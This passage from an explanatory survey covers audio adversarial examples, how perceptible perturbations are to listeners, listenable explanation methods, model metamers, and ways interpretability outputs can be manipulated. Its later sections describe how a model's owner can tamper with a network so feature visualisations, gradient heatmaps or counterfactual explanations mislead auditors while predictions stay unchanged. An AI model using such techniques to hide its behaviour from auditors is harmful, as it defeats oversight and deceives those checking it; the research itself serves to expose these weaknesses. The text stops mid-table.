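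A waveform shows when a recording is loud but not which frequencies it contains. A spectrogram shows both. To make one, a program cuts the waveform into short overlapping windows and uses a Fourier transform to find the strength of each frequency in each window. Time usually runs from left to right and frequency from bottom to top, and stronger frequencies are brighter. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), Qin, Carlini and colleagues used windows of 2,048 samples, about an eighth of a second, and started a new one every 512 samples.

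The picture leaves out the phase, which is the point each wave has reached in its cycle. Two waves of the same frequency and strength make a wave twice as strong if they rise and fall together, but cancel out if they are half a cycle apart. A program needs both strength and phase to rebuild a waveform. If someone edits the strengths, the old phases may no longer match them.

Suppose a recording contains a dog barking in the rain. At one frequency in one window, the bark has a strength of 3 and a phase of 0 degrees, and the rain has a strength of 4 and a phase of 90 degrees. Together they have a strength of 5 and a phase of 53 degrees. A program that perfectly removes the rain from the spectrogram will lower the 5 to 3. If it then reuses the recording's phase, the rebuilt wave will be 53 degrees out of step with the real bark. The error has a strength of 2.7, almost as much as the bark. In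 *LMAC-TD*, Mancini, Paissan and colleagues (2024) blame this practice for artefacts in an earlier method of explaining audio classifiers.

Overlapping windows can also partly undo an edit to a spectrogram. With the settings that Qin and colleagues used, each sample belongs to four windows. Suppose all four give a sample the value 0.20, and someone erases one window, so that it gives 0 instead. If the program takes a plain average, the sample becomes 0.15, so most of the erased sound returns. The spectrogram of the rebuilt waveform will not match the edited one.

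Many classifiers receive a mel-spectrogram, which merges neighbouring frequencies into bands. Praher, Prinz and colleagues (2021), in *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification*, studied a singing detector whose input has 80 bands and 115 time steps, or 9,200 numbers for about 1.6 seconds of music, compared with about 36,000 in the waveform. Many sounds can give the same mel-spectrogram, so nobody can recover the exact waveform from it.

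As with a saved picture, researchers who alter a spectrogram directly should therefore check the finished version by rebuilding the waveform, computing a new spectrogram from it and running the classifier again.

### Ways to present the change

The simplest way to present a changed sound is to play the original and the altered recording in turn. Short phrases at equal volume work best, and the listener should be able to replay them. A program can also play the two versions in sync and switch between them. A faint hiss in the altered version then starts and stops, much as changed pixels flicker when two pictures alternate.

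A program can instead play the perturbation alone, multiplied by a gain. If the perturbation peaks at 0.005, a gain of 100 raises the peak to 0.5. A gain above 200 would push the peak past 1, and clipping would add a harshness that isn't in the perturbation. As with a difference image, listeners need to know the gain to judge the size of the change. They also hear the perturbation without the speech that may have covered it, so a hiss that is obvious in this version could be inaudible in the altered recording.

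Side-by-side spectrograms of the original and changed recordings show when and at which frequencies the sound changed. Their colours usually follow a logarithmic scale, which makes changes in quiet passages conspicuous. If a perturbation adds 0.01 to the strength of one frequency during a loud vowel, where the strength is 1, the 1% increase is too small to see. The same addition during a pause with a strength of 0.0001 multiplies the strength by about a hundred and leaves a bright patch.

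In *I Guess That's Why They Call it the Blues*, Kelly and Chockler (2026) print a pair of spectrograms for a sung recording whose label changed from "calm" to "sad". They describe the change in amplitude as imperceptible, but the second spectrogram has a small spike of noise after about 1.6 seconds. A viewer can find the spike but can't tell from it why the classifier's answer became "sad".

### Measuring distortion in decibels

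Carlini and Wagner measured the size of a perturbation relative to the recording:

distortion in decibels = 20 · log₁₀(peak of δ) − 20 · log₁₀(peak of x)

The peak is the largest absolute value in the list. If the recording peaks at 0.5 and the perturbation δ at 0.005, the distortion is −46 − (−6) = −40 decibels (dB). Each further drop of 20 dB means the perturbation's peak is one tenth as high. The peak of δ is its L∞ size, so the distortion is the L∞ measure used for images, expressed on a logarithmic scale relative to the recording's peak.

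"Audio Adversarial Examples: Targeted Attacks on Speech-to-Text" describes altering 100 speech recordings towards ten wrong phrases each. The speech recogniser DeepSpeech output the chosen phrase every time. The paper also describes a harder test, in which the chosen phrase was as long as DeepSpeech can output (50 characters per second of audio), and another that started from classical music without speech.

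| Recording and result | Average distortion | Perturbation's peak as a share of the recording's |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, transcribed as another phrase | −31 dB | 2.8% |
| Speech, transcribed at 50 characters a second | −18 dB | 13% |
| Classical music, transcribed as a phrase | −20 dB | 10% |

The distortions varied widely around these averages, with 95% of those for the ordinary speech recordings between −15 and −45 dB, or between 18% and 0.6% of the recording's peak. Carlini and Wagner also describe the altered recordings as over 99.9% similar to the originals. That figure probably refers to power, which is proportional to the square of the waveform's height. A distortion with 2.8% of the recording's height has only 0.08% of its power, so the same perturbation can seem much smaller when a writer reports power instead of height.

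A plot of the waveforms is even less informative. Carlini and Wagner overlaid 500 samples, about three hundredths of a second, of an original waveform and an altered one with a distortion of −30 dB. The lines almost coincide. If the tallest peak in such a plot were 30 mm high, the perturbation would move the line by at most 1 mm.

### Why decibels do not settle whether people can hear it

Carlini and Wagner compare 31 dB to the difference between a person talking and the background noise in a quiet room. That noise is easy to ignore during speech, but a listener may notice it when the talking stops. The decibel formula compares the peaks of the perturbation and the original recording, which can occur at different times. Suppose a speaker shouts one word with a peak amplitude of 0.5 and then pauses, leaving background noise at 0.001. A steady hiss added at 0.005 measures −40 dB because its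 peak is a hundredth of the shout's, but it is five times as high as the noise in the pause. A single click at 0.005 would also measure −40 dB, although it sounds very different.

Hearing also depends on frequency. *Dompteur* (2021) describes three limits on what people can hear. Even in silence, people can't hear a sound below a certain level, which varies with its frequency. A loud sound can also hide a quieter one at a nearby frequency, which is called frequency masking. In temporal masking, a sound hides another of the same frequency that comes close to it in time.

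Suppose a loud whistle at 1,000 Hz raises the quietest level a listener can hear at 1,100 Hz to 50 dB, but leaves it at 10 dB at 4,000 Hz. These invented figures are sound levels, not distortions measured relative to the recording. A perturbation at 30 dB would then be inaudible at 1,100 Hz and clearly audible at 4,000 Hz. Without the whistle, it might be audible at both frequencies.

Qin and colleagues used a model of frequency masking to keep perturbations where the speech would cover them. They point out that a masked perturbation doesn't have to be quiet in absolute terms. The perturbation with the higher decibel level therefore isn't always easier to hear. One at −30 dB under a loud vowel may be harder to hear than one at −40 dB in a pause.

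Another common measure, the signal-to-noise ratio, compares the power of the whole recording with the power of the whole perturbation. Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025) report in *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* that it also tracks listeners' judgements poorly. They recruited 200 volunteers to compare ten-second clips of music with altered versions. The rank correlation between the signal-to-noise ratio and people's ratings was 0.18, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. When people instead chose which of two altered clips sounded more like the original, the correlation was 0.26. The best existing measure reached 0.44 on that task, and a model that Liu and colleagues trained for the purpose reached 0.65.

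Their perturbations were random noise and ordinary edits, such as changes of pitch and speed, rather than changes optimised to fool a model. The edits probably lowered the correlations. Slowing a song by 1% barely changes how it sounds, but the two waveforms soon drift out of step, so subtracting one from the other leaves a large difference and the signal-to-noise ratio is poor, even though few people notice the change. For faint noise added to an otherwise unchanged recording, the ratio may be a better guide than these figures suggest.

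### What listeners noticed

Qin and colleagues tested their masked perturbations on 80 people recruited online and excluded three who failed simple checks. Each person wore headphones, answered one kind of question 20 times and could replay the recordings. All the altered recordings caused a speech recogniser called Lingvo to output a chosen sentence.

| Question | No perturbation | Method of Carlini and Wagner | Masked perturbation |
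|---|---|---|---|
| Does this recording contain any noise? ("yes") | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Which of these two is more natural? (chose the original) | 50% expected | 82% | 66% |
| Are these two identical? ("yes") | 85% | 24% | 76% |

When people heard one recording by itself, the difference between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant. When they could compare it with the original, they chose the original 66% of the time, as they would if they heard a difference on about a third of the trials and guessed on the rest. The perturbation was therefore hard to notice without the original, but people could sometimes hear it when they compared the two.

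Carlini and Wagner called their perturbations nearly inaudible and invited readers to listen. In the later test, two thirds of the answers reported noise. That test used a different recogniser and different recordings, so its percentages may not apply to the original examples.

Other sounds in the session can also influence the answers. In a second study, Qin and colleagues used perturbations designed to survive the echoes of simulated rooms, which made them much easier to hear. Listeners reported noise in only 6% of their answers about unaltered recordings, compared with 19% in the first study. The researchers suggest that the obviously noisy recordings made the clean ones easier to recognise. Researchers therefore need to play unaltered recordings in the same session as the altered ones, rather than use a baseline from another experiment.

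Masking was less effective at hiding these stronger perturbations. People reported noise in all the recordings made without masking and in 83% of those made with it. The nearly inaudible perturbations from the first study never produced the chosen sentence in the simulated rooms, so that study's listening results do not apply to recordings that still work after playback in a room.

### Can people hear the words the recogniser outputs?

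A person may hear that a recording is noisy without hearing any hidden message. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, asked listeners to write down what they understood in altered speech. The listeners recognised only the original words, not the ones the speech recogniser produced. This would be expected if the clear speech dominates, and it doesn't show whether the perturbation contains anything speech-like.

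People can understand more of a sound than they can write down. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, studied synthetic commands that speech recognisers accept but that people reportedly hear as meaningless noise, with no clear speech laid over them. Participants who couldn't transcribe these sounds could still distinguish them from closely matched sounds that were not speech. They could also complete common phrases after hearing the first part in this form, and solve simple sums presented the same way.

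These tasks narrow the possible answers, as the lists of labels did in the experiments with fooling images. A listener who knows that a sound contains a common phrase can guess the ending from its rhythm and a few recognisable syllables. The results show that people can find some meaning in the sounds, but not that they hear what the recogniser transcribes. *I am bad* (Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins, 2025) reports that a speech recogniser inside an audio-language model transcribed words from audio that is largely meaningless to listeners.

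### Explanations that play part of a recording

A heatmap on a spectrogram is hard to interpret because few people can recognise a sound from its picture. Listenable explanations instead let people hear the part of the recording that most affects the classifier's answer, usually by removing the rest.

One such method, audioLIME, first splits a recording into sources, such as a voice and drums. It is a version of LIME, a technique that switches parts of an input on and off and fits a simple formula to the classifier's outputs:

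output ≈ b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

Each z is 1 if a part is present and 0 if it is absent, and each w is that part's weight. Suppose a classifier gives a song a probability of 0.9 for "rock", which falls to 0.8 without the voice, 0.3 without the drums and 0.2 without both. The drums then have a weight of 0.6 and the voice 0.1, so the listener hears the drums as the explanation. Kelly and Chockler point out that this approach cannot divide a recording with only one source, such as an unaccompanied singer.

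*Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers* (Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan, 2024) presents L-MAC, which selects cells of the spectrogram instead. It trains a network to keep enough cells for the classifier to repeat its answer, while the cells left over are not enough. Even if the classifier uses a mel-spectrogram, L-MAC applies the selection to an ordinary spectrogram and reuses the original phase so that people can listen to the result.

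Fifteen people rated explanations of nine recordings on a scale from 0 to 100. Each recording was a mixture of two sounds, which might be a dog and a siren. For five of the mixtures, the table compares the ratings with fidelity, which a larger test measured as how often the classifier was more confident about the selected part than about the whole mixture. Listen-to-Interpret is an earlier method.

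| Method | Average rating | Classifier more confident about the selected part |
|---|---|---|
| Listen-to-Interpret | 50.8 | 5.0% |
| L-MAC | 64.0 | 60.6% |
| L-MAC, adjusted for better sound | 67.2 | 45.9% |

Participants rated the better-sounding version highest, although it scored worse on fidelity. This is partly because they saw the predicted class and rated how well the explanation matched the part of the recording associated with that class, while also paying attention to sound quality. If a classifier recognised dogs by the hiss of a particular microphone, participants would rate a clean bark highly and the hiss poorly, even though only the hiss would correctly explain the prediction.

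Paissan and colleagues also replaced the classifier's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer. L-MAC's selections changed substantially, while Grad-CAM heatmaps barely changed. The change in L-MAC's selections is better evidence than the ratings are that its explanations depend on the classifier.

Mancini and colleagues avoid reusing the phase by producing the explanation directly as a waveform. Their method, LMAC-TD, adds parts of SepFormer, a network that separates overlapping sounds. When nineteen people rated nine recordings, two of the three versions of LMAC-TD scored higher than L-MAC, and the third scored about the same.

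In that third version, the separating part of the network received the recording but none of the classifier's internal activations, although its training had used the classifier's outputs. Its explanations made the classifier more confident on 46.5% of recordings in one test, compared with 36.3% for L-MAC and 69.8% for the best version of LMAC-TD. A network that is good at isolating sounds can evidently do well on this measure without using the classifier's internal activations. As with image generators, the second model may be part of what makes the explanation convincing.

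None of these methods generates a full counterfactual sound. Selecting the bark can show that it was enough for the answer "dog", but not how it would have to change for the answer to become "wolf", because that might require sound that isn't in the recording. *AudioGenX* (2025), which explains models that generate audio from text, uses "counterfactual" for a change to the text rather than to a recording. The task has no class labels, so the method removes important parts of the text and measures how much the output changes.

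### Testing an explanation against a known cause

Adversarial recordings can help test whether an explanation finds the right part of a sound, because the researcher knows what changed. Praher and colleagues altered music until a singing detector switched between "singing" and "no singing". They divided each spectrogram into 20 segments and used LIME, an explanation method, to find the three that mattered most to the new answer. They then added the perturbation to the original spectrogram in only those three segments. If LIME had found the cause, this should have been enough to switch the answer.

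The model's answer changed for only 21% to 53% of the excerpts, depending on the direction of the change and on whether the researchers had altered the waveform or the spectrogram. Choosing the segments where the perturbation was strongest worked better in almost every comparison. Praher and colleagues also ran a stricter test on excerpts for which one altered segment was enough to change the answer, and LIME picked that segment less than half the time.

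The test may be slightly unfair to LIME, which measures what happens when a segment of the altered recording is blanked out. An answer of "singing" could depend partly on unaltered music elsewhere in the recording, and highlighting that music would then be correct. But that doesn't give a user a reason to trust that three highlighted segments contain the cause of a mistake.

LIME did much better when the researchers drew conspicuous shapes on the spectrogram until the prediction changed from "no singing" to "singing". It highlighted the shapes, and a reader who saw only those examples would probably have trusted it. Praher and colleagues warn against judging explanations by whether they look reasonable, because people can then accept ones that miss the real cause.

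### Changing one frequency

Kelly and Chockler's method, FreqReX, searches for the frequencies responsible for a classifier's answer without using its gradients or weights. It applies one Fourier transform to the whole recording and tries different combinations of frequencies. A "sufficient" set gives the original answer by itself. A "necessary" set also does this, and removing it from the recording changes the answer. For one blues recording, removing the necessary set changed the label to "hiphop". The altered recording is a counterfactual made by deletion, and a listener can play both it and the removed part.

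The tests covered five classifiers of musical genre, using 30-second clips, and three classifiers of emotion, using recordings of singing. Depending on the genre classifier, an average of 0.1% to 2.2% of the frequencies was enough for the label "classical", compared with 11% to 40% for "rock".

Kelly and Chockler then added together the sufficient sounds from different recordings of the same genre. Three of the classifiers still labeled a combination of all 99 such sounds "classical", although to people the combinations don't sound like any particular genre of music. These combinations are the audio equivalent of fooling images. They need not be metamers, which the next section covers, because only the label has to match, not the model's internal activations.

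According to the paper's summary, changing one of about 240,000 frequencies altered the classification 58% of the time, but the detailed results are more varied. For each classifier, FreqReX could change up to 1,000 frequencies. The 58% comes from one of the five genre classifiers and appears to be a share of the successful changes, since the discussion of an emotion classifier interprets the same column that way. If so, multiplying the 58% by the reported success rate gives the share of all recordings.

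| Classifier | Task | Answer changed with up to 1,000 frequencies | Share of these that needed only one | One frequency, share of all recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilHuBERT, first version | Genre | 79% | 58% | 46% |
| DistilHuBERT, second version | Genre | 78% | 48% | 37% |
| Wav2Vec2 | Genre | 55% | 40% | 22% |
| Whisper | Genre | 82% | 25% | 21% |
| AST | Genre | 48% | 18% | 9% |
| Wav2Vec2 | Emotion | 99% | 79% | 78% |
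| DistilHuBERT | Emotion | 75% | 35% | 26% |
| Whisper | Emotion | 99% | 9% | 9% |

A 30-second clip sampled 16,000 times a second has 480,000 samples, which give about 240,000 frequencies spaced a thirtieth of a hertz apart. Strengthening just one of them adds a steady tone that lasts for the whole clip. The tone may be faint or obvious, because the proportion of frequencies changed doesn't determine how loud the change is.

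Kelly and Chockler also confined the changes to short windows. They report that these changes altered the answer for 62% of inputs and that some were too small to hear. They appear to have judged audibility themselves, without a listening test like the one Qin and colleagues ran.

The frequencies can also suggest faults to investigate. Two genre classifiers relied on frequencies near 8,000 Hz for hip-hop, metal and pop, a range that Kelly and Chockler say people don't usually associate with musical information. At 16,000 samples a second, 8,000 Hz is the highest frequency a recording can hold, so the pattern might come from how somebody converted the files. Filtering out that range and rerunning the classifiers would show whether they depend on it, and comparing differently converted copies could help find the source.

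Rounding can undo these changes, as it can undo small changes to an image. Kelly and Chockler report that the changes often disappear when a program saves the recording as a WAV file with whole-number samples. The classifier changes its answer when it receives the unrounded numbers, but a person who plays the saved file may hear a recording that still gets the original label.

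## What do these images and sounds fail to show?

A perturbation that flips a classifier's answer shows one change the classifier responds to. It doesn't show the changes the classifier ignores, some of which are large enough to turn a picture of one thing into a picture of another. Someone can also modify a model so that the pictures made from it mislead, while it classifies ordinary photographs as before. Even with an unmodified model, each altered picture only shows how the model responds to a change in one starting picture.

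### Changes that a model ignores

The three-pixel classifier from the first section, 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ − 0.2, gives the picture (0.6, 0.4, 0.5) a score of 0.3. An L2 change of 0.08 is enough to bring it to the border. Turning the first two pixels black changes the picture to (0, 0, 0.5) but leaves the score at 0.3, because the first pixel lowers the score by 1.2 and the second raises it by the same amount. This change is nine times as large as the one that reaches the border, but a search for a counterfactual wouldn't find it, because such a search follows changes that move the score.

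A system that ignores a change is invariant to it. Recognition needs some invariance, since a cat is still a cat when it moves to the other side of the picture. Invariance is a problem when a model ignores changes that matter to people. One way to look for this is to make metamers, which are different inputs that produce the same response. The term comes from the study of human perception, where two physically different lights can look the same colour.

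Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for networks that recognise objects or spoken words. Their procedure has three steps:

1. A program runs a natural image or sound through the network and records the activations, A, at one stage.
2. It runs white noise through the same network and records the activations, A′, at that stage.
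3. It adjusts the noise by gradient descent to reduce ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖, the relative difference between the two, over 24,000 steps.

When the activations match at one stage, they also match at every later stage, because the later stages receive only those activations as input. Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if its activations matched the original's far better than the activations of random pairs of inputs matched each other, and only if the network gave the metamer and the original the same label. They added no preference for smooth or realistic results. Such a preference would have hidden the differences they wanted to measure.

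People then tried to recognise the metamers. In the vision experiments, each picture appeared for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise mask, and the viewer chose one of 16 categories. Metamers from early stages closely resembled the original photographs and were easy to recognise. Recognition fell at later stages. For all ten standard vision networks, it was close to chance at the last stages, although the networks still classified the metamers correctly. Many of these late metamers look like noise.

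The two hearing networks showed the same pattern. Listeners heard a two-second clip and chose the word spoken in the middle of it from 793 options. They recognised far fewer words in metamers from late stages, which sound like noise. A network can therefore recognise a word in a sound that people hear as meaningless, and a recording in which a faint hiss changes the transcription cannot show this.

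Metamers from the late layers of networks trained without labels, and of networks trained to rely less on texture, were also unrecognisable to people. Other networks usually failed to recognise the late-layer metamers of a standard vision network, and the ones they recognised more often were also easier for people. Feather and colleagues conclude that many of these invariances are specific to one network, much as Nakkiran's perturbations exploited quirks of one classifier.

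### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training made late metamers easier for people to recognise, in both vision and hearing. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not have the same benefit. For the hearing networks, perturbing the cochleagram, a spectrogram-like representation modelled on the inner ear, worked better than perturbing the waveform. But in every network that Feather and colleagues tested, late metamers remained harder to recognise than natural images or sounds.

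Penalising rough patterns during the search for metamers of an ordinary network made the pictures more recognisable, though less so than adversarial training did. As with the smoother pictures made from CLIP, the improvement came from the search, not the network.

A network's degree of robustness was a poor predictor of how recognisable its metamers were. Across 26 vision networks the correlation was 0.73, but this came mostly from the gap between networks with adversarial training and those without. Among 25 adversarially trained networks it was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet resisted attacks equally well, yet one had much more recognisable metamers. Legible perturbations were also an unreliable sign of robustness, as the dispute over "Ensemble everything everywhere" showed.

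Recognisable metamers do not prove human-like perception either. A network that passed its input through unchanged would produce perfectly recognisable metamers, because its only metamers would be the originals. The search also finds only some of a network's metamers, and may favour some kinds over others. Researchers cannot make metamers for people in the same way, because the method needs access to all of the system's internal responses. *MAME* describes a search guided by people's perceptual feedback instead.

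### Different objects with identical logits

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues produced metamers that clearly show an object. These are harder to dismiss than noise-like metamers as inputs that a classifier will never meet. The team used an invertible network, like the one Sixt and colleagues later used for their invented animals. The network's first 1,000 features are the logits for the ImageNet classes, and the classifier does not use the rest. The network has one feature for every number in the picture, so a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels would leave 149,528 features unused.

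Jacobsen and colleagues took the logits from one photograph and the unused features from another, then ran an invertible network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph but had exactly the logits of the first, and therefore the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes. The network classified ImageNet about as well as a standard ResNet-18, with an error rate of 29.5% compared with 30.4%. A gradient search produced similar pictures for a ResNet-152, which is not invertible, but their logits matched only approximately.

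The network may label both original photographs correctly and go wrong only on the combination. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that one such picture can illustrate two failures. Comparing it with the second photograph shows that the network is too sensitive, because a change that people consider unimportant has altered the answer. The network is also too invariant, because it gives the same answer as for the first photograph even though the object has changed. Researchers who study small perturbations make only the comparison that reveals excessive sensitivity.

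"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" attributes part of the problem to the usual training loss, cross-entropy, which gives a network no reason to use every feature that distinguishes the classes once a few are enough. In one experiment, handwritten digits had a single pixel added at the left edge, whose position revealed the class. A ResNet made no mistakes on these pictures, but mislabelled 73.8% of the test digits when the pixel was missing. An invertible network mislabelled 57.1%, which fell to 34.7% with an added penalty for leaving information about the class in the unused features.

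If a digit classifier uses a telltale pixel as a shortcut, a counterfactual would probably move that pixel and leave the digit unchanged. This would reveal the shortcut, but the unchanged digit would not be evidence that the classifier ignores shapes.

### When robustness goes too far

Training a classifier to withstand perturbations can make it ignore changes that matter, as *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) explains. The nearest picture that people would put in a different class lies at some distance ε* from the original. Because pixel distances match human judgement badly, some pictures that people would put in the same class as the original lie further from it than ε*. A classifier that withstands only changes smaller than ε* can still be fooled by one of these, but one that withstands changes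 larger than ε* must misclassify the nearer picture from the other class.

The two-pixel pictures of day and night are an example of the second case. The picture (0.8, 0.8) shows day, and darkening both pixels by 0.4 gives (0.4, 0.4), which shows night. A classifier that labels the first picture "day" and keeps that label for every L∞ change up to 0.4 will also label the second "day". Tramèr and colleagues give an example with photographs, in which they replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple. The change had an L2 size of 19, and random noise of the same size was imperceptible. A classifier's label should change for the pineapple but not for the noise, so no single L2 limit is right for both.

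They measured the problem on handwritten digits, where robust training works best. A program altered 100 randomly chosen digits under each budget by moving them towards digits of another class, and one of the researchers altered others by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of original and altered digits. They counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of the labellers chose the same new digit.

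| Alteration | Share that changed people's label |
|---|---|
| Few pixels changed, by program | 55% |
| L∞ budget 0.3, by program | 21% |
| L∞ budget 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞ budget 0.4, by program | 37% |
| L∞ budget 0.4, by hand | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues next tested how classifiers labelled the digits that people now read differently. With a budget of 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with people's new label 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained for that budget never did. These percentages come from a few dozen pictures at most, but the ordinary network also did better than every robust network under the other two kinds of alteration.

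One classifier came with a proof that it would keep the correct label on at least 87% of test digits after any change within a budget of 0.4. It kept the original label on 96% of the digits altered by the program. But some of those alterations had turned one digit into another, and the classifier agreed with people on only 63% of all the program's digits (60% in the paper's introduction). On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as guessing. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original label even when the alteration had made that label wrong.

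Tramèr and colleagues argue that this does not contradict the finding that adversarial training makes metamers more recognisable, because the two findings concern different things. Metamers match a network's internal features and can differ from the original picture by any amount. The altered digits differ only slightly from the original, and they test the network's final answer. A network can have more human-like features and still answer "3" for too long as a 3 is changed into a 5.

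A strip of intermediate images can expose this fault if the viewer notes when the label changes. If most people see a 5 several frames before the classifier's output changes from "3", they are using something the classifier does not use. The final frame alone would look like a good counterfactual.

### Adding the same function to every logit

The pictures so far came from models that nobody had altered to deceive a viewer. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed how easily some pictures can change when the model's behaviour does not. A classifier converts its logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

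pᵢ = exp(fᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

Here fᵢ is the logit for class i, and the sum runs over all the classes. Suppose somebody adds the same function of the picture, g(x), to every logit. Since exp(fᵢ + g) = exp(fᵢ) · exp(g), the factor exp(g) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and cancels. Every probability stays the same for every possible picture. But the gradient of each logit changes:

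∇(fᵢ + g) = ∇fᵢ + ∇g

Because g can be any smooth function, a person who controls the model can give a logit's gradient almost any appearance. The gradient of a log probability is safe from this:

∇ log pᵢ = ∇fᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇fⱼ

Adding g contributes ∇g to the first term and, because the probabilities sum to 1, also to the second, so the two contributions cancel. The same holds for the gradient of the usual loss, the negative log probability of the correct class.

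We can see this in the three-pixel example by setting the logit for A to the score 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ − 0.2 and the logit for B to 0, then adding 10x₃ to both.

| Gradient of | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Logit for A | (2, −3, 1) | (2, −3, 11) |
| Logit for B | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 10) |
| Logit for A minus logit for B | (2, −3, 1) | (2, −3, 1) |
| Log probability of A | (0.85, −1.28, 0.43) | (0.85, −1.28, 0.43) |

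A heatmap of the logit for A would now show the third pixel as by far the most important, although it has the least influence on the decision. The shift affects any visualization based on a single logit, including many common heatmaps and images made by maximizing one logit. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on VGG19, an ImageNet classifier. After the alteration, heatmaps based on logits highlighted the upper left corner whatever the input image showed, while heatmaps based on probabilities did not change.

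Whether a counterfactual image is affected depends on what the search tries to change. A search that uses probabilities, the usual loss or the difference between two logits changes the image in the same way as before. A search that raises only the logit for B can fail badly. In the example, it would brighten the third pixel, because that is the only pixel that affects B's logit. Each increase of 0.1 would raise B's logit by 1.0 and A's by 1.1, so the classifier would become more confident in A. Checking the label the classifier gives the new image would reveal this failure, but a heatmap can't be checked this way.

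Using probabilities does not give complete protection, because Srinivas and Fleuret also show that adding a tiny, rapid ripple to the loss can change its gradient greatly. A ripple of height 0.001 that oscillates as sin(10,000x) changes the loss by at most 0.001 but changes its slope by up to 10. Unlike the logit shift, the ripple slightly alters the model's output. It could mislead a search that relies on the local gradient, as gradient masking does.

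Since gradients can be arbitrary, Srinivas and Fleuret asked why the gradients of ordinary classifiers have any structure. They suggest that the logits also act as a rough model of what pictures in each class look like. To test this, they trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using loss terms that improved or worsened this implicit model. They then generated pictures by raising one logit and had a separately trained network classify them.

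| Training | Accuracy on real photographs | Generated pictures that the other network recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.6% | 80.1% |
| Implicit model improved | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Implicit model spoiled | 74.9% | 16.4% |

The second and fourth classifiers differ by less than two points in accuracy but by more than 60 points in how recognisable their pictures are. They also differ in other ways, such as how strongly they respond to noise, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the logit shift, which leaves every probability unchanged.

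### A network that treats visualisations differently

A feature visualisation is an image optimised to excite one unit of a network as strongly as possible. Researchers use such images to guess what the unit detects. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) modified a network so that these images were unrelated to what its units detect in photographs.

They started with Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier. Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. Geirhos and colleagues added a small detector, E, that outputs 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for a synthetic visualisation. They combined the three into a new unit, A, which works in effect like this:

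A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E))

The number k is large, say 100. For a photograph of a feather, with F = 9 and D = 2, the detector outputs 1, so the first term is zero and A equals 9, the feather response. During a visualisation the detector outputs 0, so the second term is zero and A equals D. An image generated to maximise A will therefore show a doughnut, although A responds to feathers in photographs.

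Geirhos and colleagues did this to every unit in the last layer, and could make units display the Mona Lisa. The detector was right 99.49% of the time, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method needed no detector. It added units that stay inactive on photographs but respond to the unusually strong activations that visualisations cause. This made all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 produce nearly the same picture without changing the network's accuracy.

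Such a network is unlikely to arise by accident, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unmodified Inception-V1. They compared its activations for a visualisation of a class with its activations for photographs of the same class. Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, the two were about as dissimilar as activations for photographs of unrelated classes. They became more similar only in the last third. This shows that the network processes the visualisations differently from photographs before responding to them, though it doesn't prove that the visualisations misrepresent what the final units detect.

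Even a perfectly optimised visualisation may not show how a unit responds to other images. Suppose two units each take two pixels with values between 0 and 1, and one computes 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ while the other computes 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂. Both respond most strongly to (1, 1) and most weakly to (0, 0), so their visualisations are identical, but for the image (1, 0) the first gives 0.9 and the second 0.1. Geirhos and colleagues prove that knowing a unit's most and least exciting images is not, in general, enough to predict its response to other images, or even whether that response will be nearer the top or the bottom of its range.

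These results apply most directly to images made without a starting photograph, such as fooling images. A counterfactual stays close to a real photograph, which should make it harder for a hidden detector to recognise. A detector might still recognise it from traces that an image generator can leave, but Geirhos and colleagues did not test this. In a network with such a detector, the altered image would change the answer, but an ordinary photograph with the same visible change might not. Their comparison of activations could also be run on counterfactuals, to check whether a picture altered towards "cat" affects the intermediate layers as photographs of cats do.

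They recommend using feature visualisations to explore a network, not to confirm a claim about it. They also consider the visualisations unreliable for a regulator auditing somebody else's model, because its owner could have tampered with it.

### Counterfactuals that conceal a shorter route

In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) attacked counterfactuals for tabular data. In their scenario, an auditor checks whether two groups have to make equally large changes to get a favourable decision. The model's dishonest owner wants to pass this check while secretly letting one group get that decision with smaller changes.

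The attack relies on how most counterfactual searches work. They start at the original input and change it step by step to lower a score that combines the model's output with the distance from that input. If the score has several local minima, the search stops at the one its starting point leads to, which may not be the nearest counterfactual. Slack and colleagues trained networks so that searches from ordinary inputs ended at distant counterfactuals. They also learned a small change, δ, that moves an input to where the search finds a much closer one. In their illustration, changing a male loan applicant's age by half a year was enough to do this.

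The table gives average distances for a dataset about crime in American communities. The favourable prediction is low risk, and the protected group is communities with a Black majority.

| Search method | Protected group | Other group | Other group after adding δ |
|---|---|---|---|
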